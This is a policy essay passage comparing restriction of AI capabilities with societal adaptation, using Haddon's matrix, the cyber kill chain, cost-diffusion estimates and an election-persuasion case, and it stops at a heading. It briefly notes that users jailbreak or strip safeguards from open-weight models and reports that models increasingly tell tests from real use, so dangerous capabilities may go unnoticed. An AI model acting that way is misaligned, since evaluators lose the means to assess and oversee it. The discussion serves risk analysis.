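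The law assigns duties to actors, so a single set of duties can cover both restriction and adaptation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its examples of suitable safety measures include training a model to refuse requests, staging access to it, and offering tools that other people can use to reduce the risks. Offering such tools can be a form of adaptation, even though the list is for developers. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and the Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to that small group. A hospital that needs a generator has no duty under the chapter, so a government that wants hospitals to prepare must create that duty, or pay for the generator,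 in some other way.

One exemption in the chapter quite closely follows the line between restricting a capability and adapting to it. Developers who sign must protect their models against theft, unless the public can already download a model with superior capabilities. Once people can download such a model, guarding a weaker one does little to stop them from getting its capabilities, so reducing harm depends mostly on adaptation.

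The distinction matters most when a developer claims that a model is safe to release. Shah and colleagues describe two ways to support that claim where misuse is concerned. The developer can show that the model lacks the capability to cause severe harm, or it can have a team attack the model's safeguards and show that they hold up well enough. It can do both largely in-house.

The developer might instead argue that the model is safe because power companies have patched their software. This could be a good argument, and Shah and colleagues expect developers to revise the thresholds for dangerous capabilities partly because society's infrastructure is adapting. But testing the model's safeguards by attacking them doesn't show whether power companies are protected. The developer would need evidence about how many companies have already installed the patches, rather than just plan to, and whether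 the patches work. For an open-weight model, it would need that evidence for every country where someone might attack a grid.

The developer also can't make the power companies keep their software up to date. Under the European code, the developer would have to report the foreseeable conditions in which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold, including power companies falling behind on their updates.

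## Earlier models of harm, from road injuries to AI misuse

Dividing harm into stages is much older than AI policy. Bernardi and colleagues note that their distinction between use, initial harm and impact resembles the one risk managers draw between cause, event and consequence. It also resembles the legal distinction between a wrong, an injury and the resulting damage. Safety researchers have used such stages for decades, first for accidents and later for attacks. Several weaknesses of their models remain when the models are applied to AI.

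### Haddon's matrix

William Haddon, an American doctor, studied injuries the way epidemiologists study disease. They explain an infection by looking at the person who falls ill (the host), the germ (the agent) and the environment in which they meet. John Gordon had proposed applying this model to injuries in 1949, but he took the agent to be an object, such as a loose board that someone trips over. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon credits the psychologist James Gibson with recognising in 1961 that the agent is energy. A moving car carries energy to the body much as a mosquito carries malaria, and an injury occurs when the body receives more energy than it can withstand.

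People can therefore reduce injuries without preventing crashes. Hugh De Haven had studied people who survived falls of 50 to 150 feet and shown that the body can withstand surprisingly large forces if they are very brief. According to Haddon, most people who died in cars would have lived if manufacturers had designed the cars to protect them in a crash.

Haddon's matrix has a row for each phase of the event and a column for each factor that contributes to it. He illustrated it with an industrial machine that can catch a worker's hand:

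| Phase | Person | Machine | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | Make workers better at avoiding injury | Shield the moving parts | Supervise the work better |
| During the event | Don't hire people who are easily injured | Shut the machine off automatically | Install alarms that other people can set off |
| After the event | Teach workers what to do when injured | Fit an emergency release | Provide medical care and rehabilitation |

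The matrix, like the 2024 framework, classifies a measure by the phase in which it takes effect, so hiring is in the middle row even though it happens long before the accident. *Estimation of radiation-induced health hazards from a “dirty bomb” attack with radiocesium*, which applies the matrix to terrorism, states this rule explicitly. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* equates the three rows with what doctors call primary, secondary and tertiary prevention. The framework's avoidance, defence and remedy roughly match the rows too, but nothing in it corresponds to the columns.

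### The ten strategies

Haddon thought a second scheme of his was in many respects more satisfactory. It lists ten ways to reduce damage from any hazard. The first two columns below are his, and the third gives a rough equivalent for AI:

| Strategy | Haddon's example | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | Not producing plutonium | Not developing a dangerous capability |
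| 2. Reduce the amount of it | Lower vehicle speeds | Training a less capable model |
| 3. Prevent its release | Impounding nuclear waste | Keeping a model's weights private |
| 4. Change the rate or place of release | Shutoff valves | Staged release |
| 5. Separate it in time or space from what needs protection | Walkways over hazards | Keeping a power plant's controls off the internet |
| 6. Put a barrier between them | Surgeons' gloves | Spam filters |
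| 7. Change the hazard's basic qualities | Roadside poles that break away | Training a model to refuse harmful requests |
| 8. Make what needs protection more resistant | Immunisation | Patching software |
| 9. Begin to counter the damage | Freeing trapped miners | Freezing stolen money |
| 10. Repair and rehabilitate | Rebuilding after a fire | Restoring lost data from backups |

On this reading, the first four strategies and the seventh are capability-modifying interventions, and the other five are adaptation. Haddon didn't separate the two groups, and he wanted people to consider all ten strategies before choosing. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, think the first strategy is valuable because people tend to assume that a dangerous product has to exist. Someone who looks only for avoidance, defence and remedy won't question that assumption,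 which is one reason to use that scheme alongside restrictions.

The list doesn't include deterrence, unless it counts as a way of preventing a hazard's release. The omission is understandable because the scheme began with energy, which can't be deterred by the threat of punishment.

Haddon warned that his schemes were aids to thought, not formulas for choosing a policy. But he firmly believed that passive measures, which protect people whatever they do, work better than active measures, which require people to keep doing something. Public health agencies had consistently found passive measures much more effective. The earliest point in a causal chain also isn't always the best place to act. Vaccination against polio, for example, acts later in the chain than keeping children out of swimming pools, but it works better.

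Phishing training is an active measure, and it barely reduced clicks in the hospital trial. Limiting what each account can access is closer to a passive measure, because it still helps when an employee is careless.

### Did thinking in stages save lives?

In 1966 Haddon became the first head of the US government's highway safety agency, where he could put his ideas into practice. *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care* (Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues) cites an estimate that federal vehicle standards based on his approach saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002, an average of about 7,600 a year.

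The estimate is less precise than it looks, because it must rely on assumptions about how many people would have died without the standards. The period it covers also begins six years before Haddon took office, so his agency doesn't deserve all the credit.

Other changes make the overall fall in road deaths hard to explain. The first two US trauma centres opened in 1966, and a 1973 law gave states money for emergency medical services, so injured people probably had a better chance of survival whatever car they were in. The fuel crisis of 1973 and 1974 also discouraged driving, but Haddon pointed out that deaths per vehicle and per mile had fallen considerably both before and after the crisis, so it can't explain the whole decline.

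Even a perfect estimate of the standards' effect wouldn't show how much the matrix contributed, because regulators might have required safer cars without it. De Haven had already made the case for protecting people during a crash in the 1940s. The road record is good evidence that measures in the middle row can save many lives, but much weaker evidence that drawing up the matrix leads people to measures they would otherwise have missed.

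### Bow-ties and layers of defence

Engineers use bow-tie diagrams for hazards such as gas leaks. They write the event in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right, and draw lines to connect them. On each line they mark the barriers that could stop a cause from producing the event, or the event from producing a consequence.

For the arms manufacturer in the spear-phishing example, the event could be unauthorised access to sensitive files, with phishing and a dishonest employee as two possible causes. Anti-phishing training is a barrier only on the line from phishing, whereas requiring a colleague's approval to open the files is a barrier on both lines. A single chain follows only one route, so this difference is easy to miss. Starting with one harm and working outwards, as Bernardi and colleagues advise, amounts to drawing a bow-tie.

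The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model explains why several barriers sometimes fail together (*Human error*, Reason, 2000). In the model, each barrier is like a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work. Others are what Reason called latent failures, such as understaffing or poor design, which can go unnoticed for years. *Understanding the “Swiss Cheese Model” and Its Application to Patient Safety* (Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, 2022) explains that his theory covers failures at four levels, with the latent ones higher up in the system than the unsafe act itself.

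Reason argued that blaming individuals distracts from these deeper causes, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. The hospital's phishing trial fits this argument well, since the click rate depended heavily on the email. *Hot cheese* acknowledges that critics have called the Swiss cheese model too simple and too static, and proposes a replacement.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in depth against human extinction*, apply layers of defence to the worst possible outcome. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. (Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" differently, for the capacity to adapt.) The probability of extinction is then a product:

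$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{start}) \times P(\text{global} \mid \text{start}) \times P(\text{everyone dies} \mid \text{global}).$$

If each probability were 10 per cent, the product would be 1 in 1,000, and halving any one of them would reduce it to 1 in 2,000. The danger is greatest when all three layers are weak, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in each.

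However, the equation covers only extinction. Halving the first probability also halves the number of catastrophes that kill millions but not everyone. Since halving the last probability prevents none of those deaths, anyone who also cares about these smaller catastrophes has an extra reason to favour prevention. The formula for phishing losses likewise understates the benefit of prevention if some of the harm occurs before later measures act.

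### The cyber kill chain

Accidents happen without anybody planning them, but a break-in to a computer network has a planner. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, therefore describe an intrusion from the attacker's side. They worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which had been dealing with patient, well-funded spies. Their "kill chain", a term from military targeting, has seven phases:

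1. **Reconnaissance.** The attackers choose a target and research it.
2. **Weaponisation.** They hide malicious code in something harmless-looking, such as a PDF.
3. **Delivery.** They get it to the target, often as an email attachment.
4. **Exploitation.** The code runs, thanks to a software flaw or a user's mistake.
5. **Installation.** It installs a program that lets them stay inside.
6. **Command and control.** The program contacts the attackers, who can now operate the machine themselves.
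7. **Actions on objectives.** They steal or damage what they came for.

This sequence covers the middle of the 2024 chain in more detail. Its first three phases belong to the use stage. The initial harm occurs in one of the next three phases or at the start of the seventh, depending on where the analyst places it.

For each phase, Hutchins and colleagues ask how defenders could detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy the attack. In the exploitation phase, for example, monitoring software can detect the malicious code, and a patch can deny the attack by fixing the flaw it relies on. In the last phase, a decoy system can deceive the attackers, like the false documents on the arms manufacturer's server.

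Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers have no inherent advantage, because they have to succeed in every phase of an attack and defenders only have to stop them in one. Attackers also reuse tools to save money, so defenders learn something from each failed attempt. In an illustrative campaign, the defenders block an attack in December and discover that it contained a previously unknown exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The attackers return in March with new packaging and a new delivery route, which get past the earlier defences, but they reuse the exploit and fail again. By June the defenders have protection in most phases.

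The argument depends on new tools being hard to get. If AI makes it easy for attackers to change everything between attempts, defenders learn much less from each attempt. As a small example, a criminal could change the sender names that recurred in the German university's experiment with almost no effort.

### A Haddon matrix for voice-cloning fraud

Suppose a criminal copies a young man's voice from an online video, phones the man's grandmother and asks her for money to get him out of trouble. The first step in filling in a Haddon matrix is to decide when the event begins and ends. Here it begins when she answers the phone and ends when the money leaves her account, which is the initial harm.

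| Phase | The family | The caller and the voice software | Banks, phone networks and the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Keep recordings of relatives private | The software company requires the speaker's consent before cloning a voice | Phone networks block calls from faked numbers |
| During the call | She hangs up and rings her grandson's usual number | A hidden mark in the cloned voice lets her phone warn her | Her bank delays large payments to new recipients |
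| After the payment | She reports the fraud at once | The company's records help police identify the caller | Her bank recovers or refunds the money |

The rows match avoidance, defence and remedy in the family's column and the last column, but less closely in the middle one. Requiring consent and adding the hidden mark both change the AI system or access to it, so by definition they are not adaptation. Identifying the caller counts as avoidance even though it happens after the payment, because it mostly protects other families by stopping or deterring later calls.

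The columns are useful because they prompt people to think about who could act. A family that asks only how to avoid such calls, defend against them and remedy the loss might list only its own precautions. The last column is a reminder that the bank can act too. By Haddon's reasoning, the bank's delay is more likely to work because it doesn't depend on a frightened woman staying calm.

A liability rule is another measure that people could easily miss. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a US law under which credit-card holders can challenge unauthorised charges above $50. The rule gives victims a remedy, but it also gives card companies a reason to invest in security, because they bear most of the loss. That second effect has no obvious place in a scheme organised by stage. In the matrix, the rule would belong with the law in the last column. Extending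 it to voice cloning would take new legislation or a bank willing to cover the loss voluntarily, since the grandmother authorises the payment herself.

### The Misuse Chain of 2023

The direct forerunner of the 2024 framework is Anderljung and Hazell's "Misuse Chain", which has three steps, each with its own kind of intervention. To misuse AI, someone first needs certain capabilities, and others can modify those capabilities. The misuse then causes harm by some route, and others can mitigate that harm and respond afterwards.

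Anderljung and Hazell define capabilities broadly enough to include things unrelated to AI. In one of their cases, from 2021, two researchers took drug-discovery software, reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules, and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the software from public data and code, so restricting the AI would have been difficult. But a poisoner would still need ingredients and someone to synthesise the toxin, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest that controls on those probably matter more than controls on the AI.

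In the 2023 chain these controls modify capabilities, but in the 2024 chain they are avoidance. Several other measures also moved:

| Measure | 2023 chain | 2024 chain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse requests | Modify capabilities | Capability-modifying intervention |
| Restricting a toxin's ingredients | Modify capabilities | Avoidance |
| Checking that real people own social media accounts | Modify capabilities | Avoidance |
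| Withholding information that attackers use | Mitigate harm | Avoidance |
| Filtering phishing emails | Mitigate harm | Defence |
| Punishing the offender | Respond | Avoidance |
| Compensating the victim | Respond | Remedy |

Avoidance thus includes measures from all three of the earlier steps. These measures all make harmful use harder or less attractive while leaving the AI alone. Grouping them makes sense for someone who wants to know what can still be done once a model is public. It also means that a government that tightens controls on chemicals is restricting capabilities according to one paper and adapting according to the other.

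The later chain also includes more kinds of harm. Anderljung and Hazell cover only intentional misuse and explicitly exclude accidents and incompetence. Bernardi and colleagues include accidents and loss of control, where there may be no user, and they note that "operation" would be a more general name for the use stage.

Two ideas in the 2023 paper have no clear place in the newer chain. One is that a change to an AI system can "amend" misuse without preventing it, so that measures taken afterwards work better. This description fits watermarks better than either category in the later division.

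The other idea is learning from an incident. In 2019 a Harvard student submitted 1,001 comments generated by GPT-2, an early language model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took them seriously until he told them what he had done. Partly as a result, the US government's comment website now asks visitors to prove they are human. Anderljung and Hazell count such changes as responses to harm. Bernardi and colleagues place this kind of learning in a separate cycle of adaptation, and in their terms the website's check would count as avoidance of the next such attempt.

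### Opponents, shared weaknesses and harms without an event

People can adapt to a defence against them, whereas a crash doesn't become more violent because the driver is wearing a seat belt. If a bank delays payments above $1,000, for example, scammers may start asking for $900. A defence against people can therefore look very effective in its first year and much less so in its third, and a trial that ends after the first year will overstate its value.

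Haddon claimed that his ten strategies apply to weapons and hostile regimes. Later researchers have also used his matrix for attacks, as *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* does for subway bombings. A Haddon matrix for dirty bombs puts the terrorists in the same column as their bomb, but terrorists, unlike a bomb, can change their plans when they learn of a countermeasure. An analyst can redo the matrix when that happens, but the method doesn't require it.

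The kill chain and the Misuse Chain both assume an opponent from the start. Anderljung and Hazell advise keeping some methods of detecting misuse secret because, like speed cameras, they work less well once people know about them. The 2024 framework considers an opponent when discussing deterrence, but its categories also have to fit accidents, so an analyst has to work out the attacker's next move separately.

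Defence can work even when attackers adapt. Spammers have been trying to get around filters for decades, yet Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it. But the companies have to keep investing, whereas a guard rail works for years with little maintenance.

Layers of defence can also share a weakness that testing each layer separately would not reveal. Suppose that each of three layers stops 900 of 1,000 attacks. If the layers fail independently, only one attack gets through all three. But if 20 of the attacks exploit a flaw common to all three layers, and the layers fail independently on the rest, about 21 get through, even though each layer still stops 900 when tested alone.

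Voice cloning can create this kind of weakness. If the grandmother recognises her relatives by voice and her bank recognises customers by voice, one technology may defeat both checks. Ringing back on a known number is a better second layer because it doesn't depend on how anyone sounds. Latent failures in Reason's model can also weaken more than one layer, as when one budget cut affects both training and maintenance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise warn of underlying conditions that weaken the layers without being an immediate threat.

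The matrix also requires an event with a before and an after. Haddon proposed defining injuries as damage that shows within 48 hours, which separates them from slow harms such as lead poisoning. Some harms from AI also build up gradually. If biased software rejects slightly too many applicants from one group, an analyst can treat a single rejection as the event, but each rejection may look reasonable, and the bias may be visible only across thousands.

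The ten strategies suit slow harms better because they deal with a hazard and whatever needs protection from it, and don't depend on a distinct event. Haddon noted that purifying water prevents disease even when nobody knows which germs are in it. Similarly, an employer could limit how much the software's score counts in hiring before anyone has traced the source of the bias. But somebody still has to notice the hazard, which may take years when the harm is slow.

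## The argument for acting after capabilities have spread

Haddon's list of strategies begins with never creating the hazard. Anyone who proposes to deal with a dangerous AI capability later in the chain should therefore explain why preventing or containing it isn't enough. Bernardi and colleagues give reasons that amount to four premises, and each invites an objection:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
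| 1. A fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach, so more people and organisations reach it. | The most advanced models keep getting more expensive, so governments can still control the few firms that build them. |
| 2. Some developers omit safeguards, some users remove or bypass them, and models leak. | An imperfect safeguard still stops many people. |
| 3. Restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. | Some restrictions block very little that is good, and some harms are bad enough to justify the loss. |
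| 4. Society can reduce some of the harm downstream at acceptable cost. | A handful of developers is easier to reach than millions of potential victims, and some attacks have no good defence. |

The conclusion is that restriction alone is not enough.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the falling cost of training to two causes. Chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to train a model to the same standard. If a developer spends $i$ dollars, the function $f_h$ gives the number of calculations the money buys, and $f_a$ gives the performance $p$ those calculations produce:

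$$p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which benefits the richest developers too.

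Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can build a model with a particular dangerous capability. As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the large developer's models can do much more.

The leader can lose this advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can no longer improve accuracy much.

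Bernardi and colleagues cite the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Bernardi and colleagues also cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 by 2024.

Newer estimates show the money and computing needed for a given capability falling, but at widely different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. For training, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found that the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls this method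 "quite unreliable".

The estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Californian research institute MIRI, depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and finds that training needs several times less computing power each year, with error bars that look "almost comically wide".

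The disagreement affects how long people have to prepare. Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today. If the cost falls by a factor of 3 a year, it reaches $1 million in a little over four years. It takes two years at a factor of 10, and less than 14 months at a factor of 60.

Small developers may also benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from the growing scale of training, because some innovations save far more computing on large models than on small ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that innovations that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6. If so, someone who trains small models would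 gain much less from the same discoveries than a frontier developer.

This weakens the premise if it is about who can train a model from scratch. But a small company or a criminal can often download a model that someone else has paid to train.

### Does control of the frontier solve the problem?

A given capability gets cheaper over time, but the leading developers keep spending more to stay ahead. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than 20 times the estimate for GPT-3. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and that a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones. Governments could therefore monitor a few firms and their suppliers. Pilz and colleagues agree that such oversight can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time".

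However, controlling the most advanced models doesn't stop a fixed level of capability from spreading. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network needs only a model good enough to find a flaw in its software. The existence of a better model doesn't hinder him unless the hospital has used it to fix the flaw. Rules can stay manageable if they cover only the leading models, but extending them to every model above a fixed level of capability would bring in more and more small developers and perhaps, someday, individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider that impractical and undesirable.

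Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett points out that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on only a few. A government that can find every large data centre may still be unable to find everyone who runs a stolen or published model.

Barnett accepts that costs are falling but argues that if control will become impossible later, governments should act now to preserve their ability to impose it, by tracking chips and keeping chip production concentrated. If they then decided to halt development, they would also have to restrict research that makes training cheaper. The first premise is therefore partly a forecast of what governments will allow. However, Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and expects restrictions on research to be hard to enforce. Controlling the frontier can gain time even if governments don't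 try to permanently prevent capabilities from spreading. How much time depends on the lag between frontier and open models.

### Safeguards that fail, and safeguards that help anyway

Even a firm that governments can control may lose control of its model. Bernardi and colleagues describe four ways safeguards fail. Some developers leave them out, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. The French company Mistral, for example, released some models without them so that users could test and refine their own safeguards. People who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and those without the weights can still get around many of them, which is known as jailbreaking. Finally, someone may leak or steal the model.

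Some safeguards are more durable than others. Bernardi and colleagues describe "unlearning", which makes a model forget a dangerous subject, as harder to undo than training it to refuse. But Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter with trivial effort. A safeguard on an open-weight model has to withstand tampering by everyone who downloads a copy, for as long as the copies exist.

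How people access a model affects how much its safeguards help. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and only ten can defeat its safeguards. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, only those ten can misuse it, and the developer may notice and close their accounts. If the model is open-weight, one of the ten can publish a version without safeguards that all 1,000 can use.

The same example shows that safeguards are useful, since the hosted model's safeguards stopped 990 people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Novices are probably the easiest people for safeguards to stop.

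But a developer can only guard against a capability it knows about. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. They also report that most risk management is still voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices. The premise therefore holds in a modest form, which is that safeguards reduce misuse but will not stop all of it.

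### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell observe that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of AI also hinder good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. One reason is that a developer sees what a user asks for but usually not why. A question about how to hack a network may come from a criminal or from someone whose job is to protect it. Those who intervene closer to the harm can use more information. A bank, for instance, can see that a customer is about to send her savings to a stranger.

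Their test for a restriction compares the harm it prevents with the good it destroys. Let $M$ be the expected harm from misuse and $U$ the value of good uses. If the restriction prevents a share $m$ of the harm and destroys a share $u$ of the good uses, it does more good than harm when $mM > uU$, or

$$\frac{M}{U} \times \frac{m}{u} > 1.$$

Anderljung and Hazell call the first fraction the Value Ratio and the second the Targetedness Ratio. (They define the second one upside down in words, but their formula has it this way round.)

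Bernardi and colleagues use virology as an example. A developer could remove knowledge of the subject from a model, or filter out requests and answers about it. Either measure might keep a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen, but it could also hinder students learning virology and scientists trying to fight disease.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that good uses of the model in virology are worth $10 million a year, and that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses it to cause an outbreak costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so the Value Ratio is 10. If the companies that make DNA to order then start screening their orders, and this stops 19 out of 20 attempts, the expected harm falls to $5 million a year and the Value Ratio falls to 0.5.

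| | Forgetting virology | Filtering requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm prevented | 90% | 80% |
| Share of good use lost | 60% | 4% |
| Net benefit without DNA screening | $84 million | $79.6 million |
| Net benefit with DNA screening | −$1.5 million | $3.6 million |

Making the model forget virology destroys most of the good uses, but it is still a better choice than the filter when there is no screening. Once screening is in place, it does more harm than good, and the filter is better. Adaptation can therefore allow more beneficial uses, because a blunt restriction may no longer be justified when society is better protected.

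The result depends heavily on the probability of an outbreak, which nobody knows. If an outbreak were ten times as likely, forgetting virology would do more good than harm even with screening. The ratios also show only whether a restriction is worth having, not which of two restrictions is better. Without screening, the filter has the higher product (200 against 15), but forgetting virology has the higher net benefit.

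Some restrictions have very few downsides. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of people, and argue that society should prefer some capabilities not to exist. They consider restrictions more likely to be warranted when other measures don't work well enough, when the harm is large, or when the restriction hardly affects good uses. Their argument supports choosing restrictions carefully, and they wrote the paper largely to defend some of them.

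Adaptation faces a similar tradeoff. A bank that delays suspicious payments will also delay some legitimate ones. Pilz and colleagues warn that protecting people from AI-driven manipulation may require monitoring their private messages. A fair comparison has to count the good uses that each approach obstructs.

### Making open release safer

The tradeoff is especially sharp for open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it, helps smaller firms compete, and spreads decisions about AI among more people. But people have already used such models to make child sexual abuse images and sexual images of others without their consent. A developer can't rely on its own filters after publishing the weights, so Bernardi and colleagues say that without adaptation, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm is to restrict openness. Adaptation could let society keep more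 of the benefits.

Pilz and colleagues are more cautious and recommend giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers, because publishing them spreads a capability immediately and irreversibly. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, and the two positions are compatible if society adapts before a model's weights are published.

### Is it easier to reach developers or victims?

The weaknesses of restriction justify acting downstream only if acting there works. It sometimes does, as with road safety and spam filtering, but a plausible measure can also achieve very little, as the hospital's phishing training did. The fourth premise is only that society can reduce some harms at acceptable cost, and its supporters have to show this separately for each measure.

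Another objection is that adaptation can require action from too many people to coordinate. A government can summon the heads of a dozen AI companies to a meeting, but not everyone who might receive a scam call. This objection is strong against measures that each potential victim has to take, such as training, but weaker where a few organisations can protect many people. One email provider's filter protects all its customers, and the few companies that make DNA to order can help protect the wider public. Power and water companies are a harder case because each may have old software and its own budget.

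Developers are also easier to reach only while there are few of them, and the first premise is a reason to expect more. One developer's open release, or one theft, can defeat a restriction on a capability by putting the model in everyone's reach. Adaptation usually fails more gradually. If only half the banks in a country check large transfers, their customers are still safer, although some criminals will move to the other banks.

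The objection that some attacks have no good defence is harder to answer. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Adaptation may still help by making the ingredients harder to get. If that fails, restricting the capability may be the best option left, even if some people get round it. Anderljung and Hazell note that rogue actors might train their own model to design toxins, but argue that it is still better if fewer people can do so.

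### What conclusion survives

The argument doesn't need all four premises. If governments kept every powerful model in the hands of a few firms, safeguards could still fail. If safeguards never failed, restrictions would still block good uses, and adaptation might prevent some of the same harm with fewer drawbacks. But if adaptation can't reduce any harm without unacceptable drawbacks, the other three premises give no reason to try it.

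Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that adaptation is enough. Suppose a capability would cause 100 units of harm without countermeasures. Restriction alone reduces this to 40, adaptation alone reduces it to 70, and the two together reduce it to 28. All four premises could be true in this case, yet a government that could choose only one approach should choose restriction.

The premises also do not show that the next dollar should go to adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues urge an increased focus on adaptation, which is a stronger claim than saying that restriction is insufficient. To support it, they would need to compare what extra spending on each approach would achieve, and the four premises contain no such comparison.

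If restrictions would leave some harm, and society can adapt to reduce part of that harm, with benefits that outweigh the drawbacks, then adding adaptation to those restrictions is better than relying on them alone. If adaptation has already made misuse much less dangerous, a government may also have reason to replace a broad restriction with a narrower one.

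## Worked example: election manipulation

Elections are a hard test of adaptation, because Romania recently tried the most drastic measure on the list, annulling a presidential election and holding it again.

In the threat Bernardi and colleagues describe, someone uses generative AI to make text, audio or video that misleads voters, such as a fake recording of a candidate. The initial harm is that voters form false views about the election that they wouldn't otherwise hold. The impact is that the result no longer reflects what voters want and that people lose trust in elections, which can lead to political instability.

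Some of these false views are easy to recognise, such as a voter's belief that a Tuesday election is on Thursday. But Bernardi and colleagues also include voters manipulated into weighing the candidates differently than their "authentic selves" would. Such manipulation is much harder to recognise, since every campaign tries to change how voters weigh the candidates.

### Can AI change voters' minds?

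In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues wrote that the best language models were about as persuasive as people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models are now more persuasive than experts, at least in writing. In three of its four experiments, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

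| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

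The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell them apart, since the share of false claims they heard was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

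This suggests a measure that isn't on Bernardi and colleagues' list. A messaging service could limit how much and how quickly an account can message strangers, without reducing the AI system's capabilities. But the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and a campaign could run thousands of such conversations at once.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A burst of AI persuasion in the week before a vote is therefore probably more worrying than the same effort six months earlier.

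Reach may matter more than persuasiveness. Few voters will spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger unless they are paid, as the study's participants were. If one voter in 50 had such a conversation and moved by 12.9 points, the average across the electorate would move by about a quarter of a point. That could matter in a very close race, though a point on an attitude scale isn't a percentage point of the vote.

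The experiments also measured persuasion, which is different from deception. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. If an AI system changes a voter's mind with true and relevant claims, the initial harm is hard to identify.

### The liar's dividend

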